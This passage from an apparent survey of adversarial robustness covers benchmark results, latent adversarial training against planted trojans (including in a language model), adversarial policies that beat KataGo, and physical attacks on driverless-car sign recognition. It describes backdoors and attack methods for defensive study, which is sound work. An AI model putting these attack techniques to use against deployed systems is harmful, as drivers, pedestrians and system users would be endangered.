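Kang and colleagues also tested networks with no adversarial training. A ResNeXt-101 first trained on about a billion photographs scored 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations of training pictures, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Altering a million existing pictures thus improved scores against unforeseen attacks more than adding a billion new ones, although ℓ₂ adversarial training improved them far more than either.

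The paper's later revision, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), keeps the title and original date but cites work from 2023 and largely rebuilds the benchmark. The new benchmark covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has 19 attacks, eight of which form the main test. The score is now the average accuracy under those eight. The table also shows two of them, JPEG changes and a "kaleidoscope" of coloured polygons laid over the picture.

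| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 4/255 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ₂ training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
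| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, has the highest average. Larger and more recent networks also did better. In two generations of ConvNeXt, increasing the size from about 28 million parameters to 198 million roughly doubled the score. Ordinary progress in computer vision has thus brought some protection against these attacks, but almost none against ℓ∞ changes. Even the best network in the table still gets nearly three in four pictures wrong, averaged over all eight attacks.

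### Training on several kinds of attack at once

Kang and colleagues found little benefit in training on two kinds of attack instead of one. In one test, they attacked each training picture with both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ changes and trained on whichever did more damage. This took twice the computation of ℓ₂ training and raised the best unforeseen score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ₁ gave worse results than ℓ₁ alone at the same strength. All three attacks limit the size of pixel changes, so adding a second one may have added little variety.

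Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain on CIFAR-10. They tested an existing method that trains a second network to generate varied noise, so that the classifier learns to resist several kinds of pixel change. It reached 51.1% on the benchmark, which they compare with 21.4% for the best result from training on a single kind of change. But in their own results, ordinary ℓ₂ adversarial training reached 45.8% with the same network design, so the true gain is probably closer to five points than thirty.

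Other ways of adding variety gave similar improvements. PixMix, which blends training pictures with other images, raised the score of an ℓ∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4%. A WideResNet-28-10 scored 41.5% after ℓ∞ training on the 50,000 original pictures and 51.5% after training on about a thousand times as many synthetic ones. The second network trained with half the attack budget, but a smaller budget lowered the score in the PixMix tests, so the gain probably came from the extra pictures. Training on attacked pictures can therefore improve robustness to attacks not used in training, although the second network still misclassified about half the pictures under unforeseen attack.

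### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

All these methods need examples of some attack. Latent adversarial training tries to do without examples of the failure itself by changing the network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g and trained it to minimise

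Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Ordinary adversarial training adds the perturbation δᵢ to the input xᵢ. Adding it to the internal state f(xᵢ) instead lets the search find states that cause a failure, even if nobody knows which input would produce them. Some of the states it finds correspond to no possible input, so part of the training guards against failures that cannot happen.

Casper and colleagues planted "trojans" in each model. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, such as a small patch that makes an image classifier return a particular wrong label. They then trained the model further on clean data and measured whether the trojans still worked. They also tested the models on new kinds of attack, including 18 from the ImageNet-UA collection for the image classifier. Because more robust models are usually less accurate, they compared methods by the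 area under a curve of each method's best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, latent training gave the best trade-offs throughout. The improvement in the area was 68% greater than with ordinary adversarial training, both for new attacks and for patch trojans, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features of a picture. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1% on both tests. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model that Casper and colleagues wanted to forget harmful text, latent training did better on one dataset and about equally well on another. Against the same trojans, it did better than training on perturbed word representations when they used one dataset and worse when they used the other.

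Some of the training made new failures worse. Most versions of the ResNet-50 became less robust to the 18 new attacks after further adversarial training with ordinary pixel changes. This differs from the gains on ImageNet-UA, but Casper and colleagues adjusted an already trained network for a single pass through the data, and some of their runs did improve. In the language model, certain settings of adversarial training, latent adversarial training and even training with random noise strengthened the trojans. A developer who did not know about a trojan would have had no sign of this.

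They also found latent training less predictable than the ordinary kind and sensitive to the choice of layer. They tried several layers and kept one that gave good accuracy and robustness. Choosing a layer would be harder in practice, because a developer cannot measure robustness to a failure that nobody has discovered.

### Go as a test case

In image benchmarks, people can dispute which changes are fair and whether an attacked picture still shows its original object. The board game Go avoids both problems because its rules fix every legal move and each game has a winner. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Go programs also play far better than people, so poor general ability cannot simply explain a weakness.

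KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. At 64 visits per move, it is already superhuman.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and it learned only from its own moves. Its first strategy got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on a technicality. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

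Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed. They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often failed to notice the danger until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, where each move can take more than an hour. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. A human expert learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

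### Updating KataGo after each attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later added positions that players had found online. This is a rare record of a developer continuing to train a publicly used system on new attacks. The old attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues continued training the attacker against the updated networks, as did Tseng, McLean and colleagues later in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

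| KataGo network | Training on attacks | Win rate of a newly adapted cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Cyclic positions since December 2022 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Positions from the two latest attacks as well | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI. The rates show that each update stopped the attack it was made for but left room for a variant. They do not form a clean trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack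 won 91% of games at 512 visits.

KataGo's developer wanted to keep the program strong in normal games, so attacks made up only a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues trained it more heavily against attacks, over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The last version also beat all eight earlier attackers.

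They then trained a new attacker without using any of the intermediate versions. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. At low visits, it learned to win sooner than the first cyclic attacker had against the undefended KataGo. The ninth attacker in the series, trained with about a quarter of the defended program's computation, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

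The new attacker had rediscovered the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different shape. Beginners can learn to defend against such rings from a short explanation, and small differences in shape hardly matter to them. KataGo trained on many examples over nine rounds and still did not learn the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer called the number of kinds of cyclic fight "combinatorically large", so the kind an attacker settles on is fairly arbitrary. If so, covering them one by one would take an enormous number of examples.

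Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design was to blame. They replaced the network with a vision transformer, trained from scratch to the level of top human players. An adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never have a reason to explore such positions. In the 2025 published version, they still conclude that none of their defences withstood attackers trained specifically against them.

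The result is hard to dismiss as a problem of weak models or vague definitions. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and an attacker needs to play thousands of games against a copy of the victim.

### The advantage of moving second

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The Go results follow a simple pattern: the defence wins when KataGo trains after the attacker, and the attack recovers when the attacker trains after KataGo. The same holds for any contest in which each side picks a strategy and the second to pick knows what the first chose. If a is an attack and θ a defended model, then

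min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a) ≥ max over a of min over θ of L(θ, a).

On the left the defender commits first, and on the right the attacker does. Suppose the defender has two models, one that fails only against blur and another that fails only against stripes. If the attacker must commit first, the defender can always pick the model that withstands the attack. The attacker always wins if the defender must commit first, by using whichever attack the chosen model fails against. The defender commits first whenever a model's parameters stay fixed after release.

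Developers of published defences often reverse this order without saying so. They pick an existing attack, adjust their model until it resists that attack and report the result. An attacker who reads the paper can look for the part of the defence that stopped the attack and work around it. Croce and Hein, for example, got around vanishing gradients by changing the loss function. Kaufmann and colleagues, like RobustBench, exclude defences that hide gradients, because earlier work showed that hiding them does not stop an attacker.

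Even attacks of the same type need to be adjusted to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents that learn by trial and error against 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. A test with one fixed setting can therefore make a defence look strong because the setting suits a different defence.

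### Making attacks expensive

A defender may only need to make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile, without stopping every one. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more computation against the updated KataGo than against the original, and thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make attacks impractical. The new attacker's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits also fits this view, since the original KataGo had lost 97% of its games with the same amount of search.

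The amount of computation required still favours the attacker in Go. Anyone who could have built the victim can easily train an attack that uses 5% as much computation, and a person who has learned the cyclic trick needs no computation at all. Defending against a known attack also takes little computation, but somebody has to find the attack first. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. KataGo's developer avoided most of that computation because researchers and players supplied the attacks.

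Tseng and colleagues therefore consider faster ways of generating varied attacks one of the most promising routes to a robust program. Another is to train the program against a population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. Searching for failures in simulated worlds applies a similar idea outside games. Defenders could also update the model while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, which would remove the attacker's advantage of moving second. Both sides already adapt in advertising. Kang and colleagues describe how advertisers alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. The Go experiments did not test a defence that changes during the attack.

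## Searching for failures in simulation

A Go program can easily play millions of practice games against an adversary, but developers of driverless cars can't crash millions of real cars to find out which situations the cars handle badly, so they use simulators. The proposal is to simulate the world, search for situations in which the car fails, train the car on them, and repeat. The search acts as an adversary, but most of the situations it looks for, such as another driver cutting in too close, also happen by accident.

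### A loop of search and training

*RCG* (2025), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, starts from a base scenario. This contains the movements of the road users, a map, the car under test and one other vehicle that serves as the adversary. The loop has four steps:

1. A program changes the other vehicle's behaviour, for instance by making it brake or swerve.
2. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the car under test reacts.
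3. The car's driving program, called its policy, learns from the outcome.
4. The adversary's program receives the paths that the car took in earlier runs and uses them to choose the next change.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) expresses the goal as

max over π of [ min over f ∈ F of J(π, f) ].

J is the driving score of policy π in environment f, and F is the set of environments that the search may build. This is the adversarial training formula with a score in place of the loss and F in place of the threat model Δ.

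*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes every method as training on scenarios drawn from some distribution q. Replaying recorded traffic, setting gradually harder lessons and training adversarially differ mainly in q, so the developer can optimise q itself.

### Why a search beats random sampling

Suppose a scene has five settings: the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, how hard that vehicle brakes, how wet the road is and how low the sun is. With 20 values for each, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. If only one of them ends in a collision, a random search that never repeats a combination will take an average of 1.6 million runs to find it.

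A search can use near misses to find failures. Each run gets a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and anything else. The search tries all 20 values of one setting, keeps the value that brought the car closest to a collision, and moves on to the next setting. If each setting affects the score independently, 100 runs are enough. In practice, settings interact (a short gap matters more at high speed, for example), so programs usually change several at once, keep the most dangerous scenes and vary those further.

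The advantage disappears if the score doesn't worsen as the search nears a failure. A car may drive perfectly until one particular pattern on a lorry makes its detector miss the lorry. The neighbouring scenes then all score as equally safe, and the search does no better than chance. Attacks on images are easier in this respect because the gradient usually indicates how to change the image even while the classifier is still correct.

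### Importance sampling

A search can show that a failure exists without showing how often it would happen on the road. Importance sampling recovers the frequency. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q in which dangerous ones are common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

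Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of these cases but never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 2 in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulates 10,000 random trips will see one such pedestrian on average and has an 82% chance of seeing no collision at all.

If the tester makes the pedestrian appear in half of the simulated trips, 10,000 runs produce about 1,000 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated collision rate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 3%, and random sampling would need about 56 million trips to be as precise.

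The method depends on knowing p, and for rare situations p is usually a guess. If pedestrians really step out on one trip in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low. A scenario that q leaves out adds nothing to the estimate, however many runs the tester makes.

### Generated worlds

Older simulators need someone to program each object and setting. A world model is a neural network that instead generates what the sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described one in *The Waymo World Model* (2026). It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera pictures and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

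Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, but Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can change the car's actions and the layout of the road and its traffic, and they can use written prompts to change the weather and time of day. They can also reroute the car in a recorded drive to see what would have happened. A search program could in principle vary all of these, although the announcement describes scenes that engineers chose.

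Waymo reports that its cars have driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million on roads without a human driver. In the announcement, it does not report how many failures it found in simulation or compare road performance before and after retraining. The announcement is therefore better evidence of what the simulator can depict than of how much safer it makes the cars.

### Improvement after retraining

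Researchers have measured the effect of retraining more directly, but in simulation. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared ways of training a driving policy by trial and error. The policy reached the chosen safety target after more than 950,000 steps when trained on adversarial scenes, but never reached it in the training time allowed when trained on replayed traffic. Final performance improved further when the scene generator produced only scenes that a good driver could get out of safely.

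*Adv-BMT* (2025) added one generated collision to each recorded traffic scene, so that ordinary and dangerous scenes were equally common. Policies trained on this mixture became more resilient in both ordinary and dangerous test scenes. The result for ordinary scenes matters because a policy trained on too many emergencies could learn to brake unnecessarily.

Both experiments support the claim that a policy learns more from searched or generated scenes than from replay. The gain on real roads could be smaller, because the policy may learn behavior that suits the simulated drivers around it.

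### Patterns that the search does not vary

In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi showed that repeated patterns such as stripes can disrupt depth estimates from paired cameras. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* calls this a "previously overlooked vulnerability".

Two cameras mounted side by side record an object at slightly different positions in their pictures. The shift between the two positions, called the disparity, gives the distance:

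distance = focal length × camera separation / disparity.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, a fence 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the fence's stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. It then measures either 30 pixels, which places the fence at 10 metres, or 10 pixels, which places it at 30 metres.

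The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system estimated that part of it was closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that such patterns also occur naturally, so the same error can happen without an attacker.

Whether a search could have found this failure depends on the simulator. *RCG* describes each road user only by position, heading and velocity, so a vehicle has no surface that could carry stripes. A more realistic simulator would have to vary surface patterns, render both cameras' views accurately and run the car's real depth software on them. Computer-vision researchers have long known that repeated textures make stereo matching ambiguous. People had probably overlooked the danger to vehicles, and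 a search can't find a danger that the simulator wasn't built to reproduce.

World models are less constrained by this limit because they can produce details that no engineer programmed. They still depend on their training videos and on what a person or search program prompts them to generate.

Rampazzi's team addressed the weakness in conventional algorithms with a software change that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. For AI models, they changed the models themselves rather than adding striped pictures to the training data. Fixing the cause can cover patterns that nobody has simulated, but someone has to understand the cause first.

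### Simulated sensors and real ones

Even when a simulator includes the right situation, its sensor data may differ from what a real car would record. These errors are hardest to detect in the scenes where a world model is most useful, because few real recordings of such scenes exist for comparison. Waymo's model also had to transfer what it had learned from two-dimensional video to three-dimensional lidar data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) notes that rain, fog and snow can weaken real lidar. A simulator that left out this effect would make the car look safer than it is.

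A search also makes the simulator's errors more important, because it picks up failures caused by those errors as well as real ones. Suppose one simulated scene in 10,000 has a rendering fault that makes the car crash, and one in 100,000 reveals a real weakness. A search that found them all would return ten false alarms for each real failure, and training on the false alarms would teach the car to cope with faults in the simulator.

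Waymo describes two sources of such faults. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original, and the quality of generated scenes is harder to keep stable the longer they run. Waymo's most realistic simulations start from real dashcam videos, which its model converts into camera and lidar data, so somebody must already have filmed the situation.

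### Altered road signs and whole vehicles

People who attack road signs face the same gap between computer and road. An ordinary adversarial example has to work in one picture, while a printed sign has to fool a camera from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore simulate these conditions too. A method called expectation over transformation looks for the change δ that does the most damage on average:

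maximise over δ: E over t of [ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ],

where t is a random change of distance, angle or lighting. Gupta and Passerone describe how one attack of this type, ShapeShifter, produced stop signs that a detector consistently took for other objects under physical conditions.

Gupta and Passerone's survey also covers attacks that leave the sign unaltered. Researchers used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Others used flickering LEDs to create stripes that a camera records but people cannot see. Reflective patches can look harmless by day and disrupt recognition at night, when headlights shine on them. Gupta and Passerone rate attacks on cameras as the least demanding, because a printed patch may be enough, whereas an attack on lidar takes a calibrated laser. They conclude that sensor inputs are the most exposed part of a car's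 vision system.

Most of this evidence concerns single detectors, and the results carry over poorly to complete cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models on sale in the United States. The researchers developed the attacks on public models and then tried them on the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, two worked every time and 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%.

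A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance of working. Real video frames resemble each other, so the moments are not independent and the true figures are less extreme. Still, when Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

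Other parts of a car can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. An attacker can adapt to this. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that earlier attacks fell short against a whole driving system, then introduced SysAdv, an attack that accounts for the rest of the system.

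*AdROD* (2026) tested a defence against SysAdv in a driving simulator. The simulated car begins to stop once it detects the stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. At higher speeds, fewer frames contain the sign, and one version of the defence had trouble tracking the attacked sign in time. A defence that works at low speeds may therefore fail at higher ones.

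The low success rates are reassuring about today's copied attacks, but less reassuring about an attacker who can practise on the target car. The two combinations that worked every time show that an individual model can be completely vulnerable.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A search needs a criterion for when the car has failed, and collisions are the easiest failures to count. But a search that looks only for collisions will find scenes in which no driver could have avoided one. A car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so hitting a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead is little evidence of a flaw in the policy. Restricting the generator in *From Attacks to Curricula* to solvable scenes helped for this reason, but it requires a definition of "solvable".

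Other failures involve no collision. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may hit nothing, and a car that waits too long at a dark traffic light looks safe if the test scores its distance from other vehicles. Gupta and Passerone also recommend measuring emergency braking, lane departures and how often a human has to intervene, among other things, in simulated tests. A car that sets off too early beside a school bus could still do well on most of these measures.

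Some failures appear only when many cars are on the road together. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo taxis became stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, but a simulation of one car over a few minutes would not show a fleet blocking the streets or draining its batteries.

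### What driverless cars have got wrong

Incidents on public roads show whether developers had anticipated the situations that caused them. The best-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve Waymo, and in most of them the company already knew about the general type of situation. These incidents cannot show how many failures simulation prevented, because those failures did not happen on the road. They also do not show how a purely data-driven system would behave, because Waymo's cars have a separate onboard layer that checks the paths their neural network proposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes this layer.

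US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's software did make its cars stop, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how they sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had anticipated the situation but not how its cars would behave a few seconds into it.

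NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was an adequate repair. The question remains open, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

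On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

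The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, so the difference was scale. A simulation would have had to include the whole fleet and the system that answers its requests to find this failure in advance. Three days later, Waymo announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

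Waymo published a simulated flood in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi in Texas drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall papers, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane. The software could therefore detect the danger but responded to it wrongly.

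NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* dates Waymo's first operational changes to the same day. Seven months later, the company paused its service in San Francisco after several taxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Simulating a flood therefore does not prove that a car can handle floods, which differ in depth, the speed of the road and whether there is another route.

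In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police officers slowing traffic on a different freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

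*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, the company had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, both for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Of the four cases, this one counts most against the idea that finding a failure is the hard part. Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since at least June and had real examples to build simulations from, but its cars were still driving into the zones five months later.

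## The long tail of rare cases

A developer can list hazards such as floods and construction zones in advance, but some situations are so odd that nobody would think to list them. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Most drivers will never see that, but most will at some point see something just as strange. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system encounters. Engineers often call one such situation an edge case.

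### Chance and choice

Suppose that situations of kind k occur with probability pₖ, and that a system fails in a share fₖ of them. Without an adversary,

failure rate = Σ pₖ · fₖ, summed over all kinds.

An adversary who can bring about any kind of situation will choose the one with the highest failure rate fₖ, however small its natural frequency pₖ. If a car always misjudges disco balls but meets one by chance on only one trip in a billion, it will rarely fail this way. Someone who deliberately carries a disco ball in front of the car can make it fail every time. A developer may therefore leave an extremely rare weakness unfixed if only chance can expose it, but not if an attacker can.

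Some failures fall between rare natural cases and adversarial examples. A bus on its side is an ordinary object in an unusual pose. A car may come across one after an accident, and a tester with a three-dimensional model of a bus could rotate the model until a classifier makes a mistake.

ImageNet-A is a collection of unedited photographs that classifiers find difficult. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), its makers gathered pictures of 200 kinds of object from sites such as Flickr and kept only those for which ResNet-50 networks assigned less than 15% confidence to the correct class. People recognise about 90% of the 7,500 pictures that remain. The selection worked like an attack because it searched for errors. ImageNet-A therefore shows that natural pictures can fool classifiers, but not how often a camera would record such a picture.

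Resistance to small pixel changes did not help with these photographs. Jia and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of CLIP, most of them trained with FARE. These models' accuracy on ImageNet-A was 34.17%, lower than that of ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, which has no adversarial training, did best in nearly all the tests, and Jia and colleagues suggest this may be due to more varied training data. If so, more data can help with rare natural pictures even where it does little against an attacker.

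### The probability of something new

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of case that have not yet appeared in the data. After n independent observations, its expected value is

Σ pₖ · (1 − pₖ)ⁿ,

because (1 − pₖ)ⁿ is the chance that kind k has not turned up in any of them. A developer cannot calculate this sum without knowing the probabilities of things that nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way around the problem during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

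missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a car records 20 obstacles: seven potholes, five fallen branches, three dogs, two ladders, a mattress, a horse and a loose wheel. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%.

We can see why this works by removing each observation in turn and checking whether the other 19 include another of the same kind. They always do when we remove a pothole, but not when we remove the mattress, the horse or the loose wheel. So three of the 20 observations would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. The estimate doesn't require a list of possible obstacles or an assumption about how many kinds there are. But with only 20 observations, it is rough and could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

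### How slowly the tail shrinks

More data always lowers the expected missing mass, but how fast it falls depends on the shape of the tail. In a common model, the k-th most frequent kind has probability proportional to k^(−a), where a must be greater than 1 for the probabilities to have a finite sum. The tail is heavier when a is smaller.

After n observations, a developer has probably seen most kinds with a probability well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of roughly n^(1/a). All kinds beyond rank K have a combined probability proportional to K^(1−a). Replacing K with n^(1/a) gives

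missing mass ∝ n^(−(1−1/a)).

For a = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so a tenfold fall in missing mass takes 100 times as much data. For a = 1.2 it is −1/6, and the same fall takes a million times as much. Working out the sum for three values of a gives these figures:

| Exponent a | Missing mass after 10,000 observations | After 1 million | After 100 million | Extra data for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
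| 2 | 0.69% | 0.07% | 0.007% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.94% | 0.20% | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 24% | 11% | 5.1% | 1,000,000 times |

With a = 1.2, one observation in twenty is still of a new kind after 100 million observations. The model has infinitely many kinds. If there are only finitely many, the missing mass falls much faster once there have been enough observations for even the rarest kind to appear. For road traffic, the value of a is a guess, because it depends on how one divides situations into kinds.

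### Unseen does not mean failed

It is tempting to read the missing mass as a failure rate. That requires the premise that a system fails on every kind of case it has not seen. More generally, let M be the missing mass, u the failure rate on unseen kinds and s the failure rate on seen ones. Then

failure rate = M · u + (1 − M) · s.

Under the premise, u is 100%, meaning that the system fails in every case of an unseen kind. With a missing mass of 1%, unseen kinds would then cause failures in 1% of all cases. If the system generalises well enough to fail in 5% of cases of unseen kinds, they would cause failures in 0.05% of all cases. A failure rate of 0.1% on familiar kinds would then cause about twice as many failures. Waymo's trouble with flooded roads and construction zones involved familiar kinds of cases.

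The premise also depends on what counts as a kind. No two photographs are identical, so if every exact picture is its own kind, a classifier's training set contains each kind once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next picture is a new kind is 100%. But classifiers label most new photographs correctly, so the premise is false at this level of detail. It is more plausible for broad kinds that require a different response, such as a police officer directing traffic against the lights. Generalisation can also fail on finer differences, as it did when KataGo failed to handle a ring of stones in a slightly new shape.

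The mathematics therefore gives the probability of encountering something new, but only tests can show what the system will do next.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 trips without a failure, this limit is 0.3%, so a car that fails on one trip in 400 could still have the same record.

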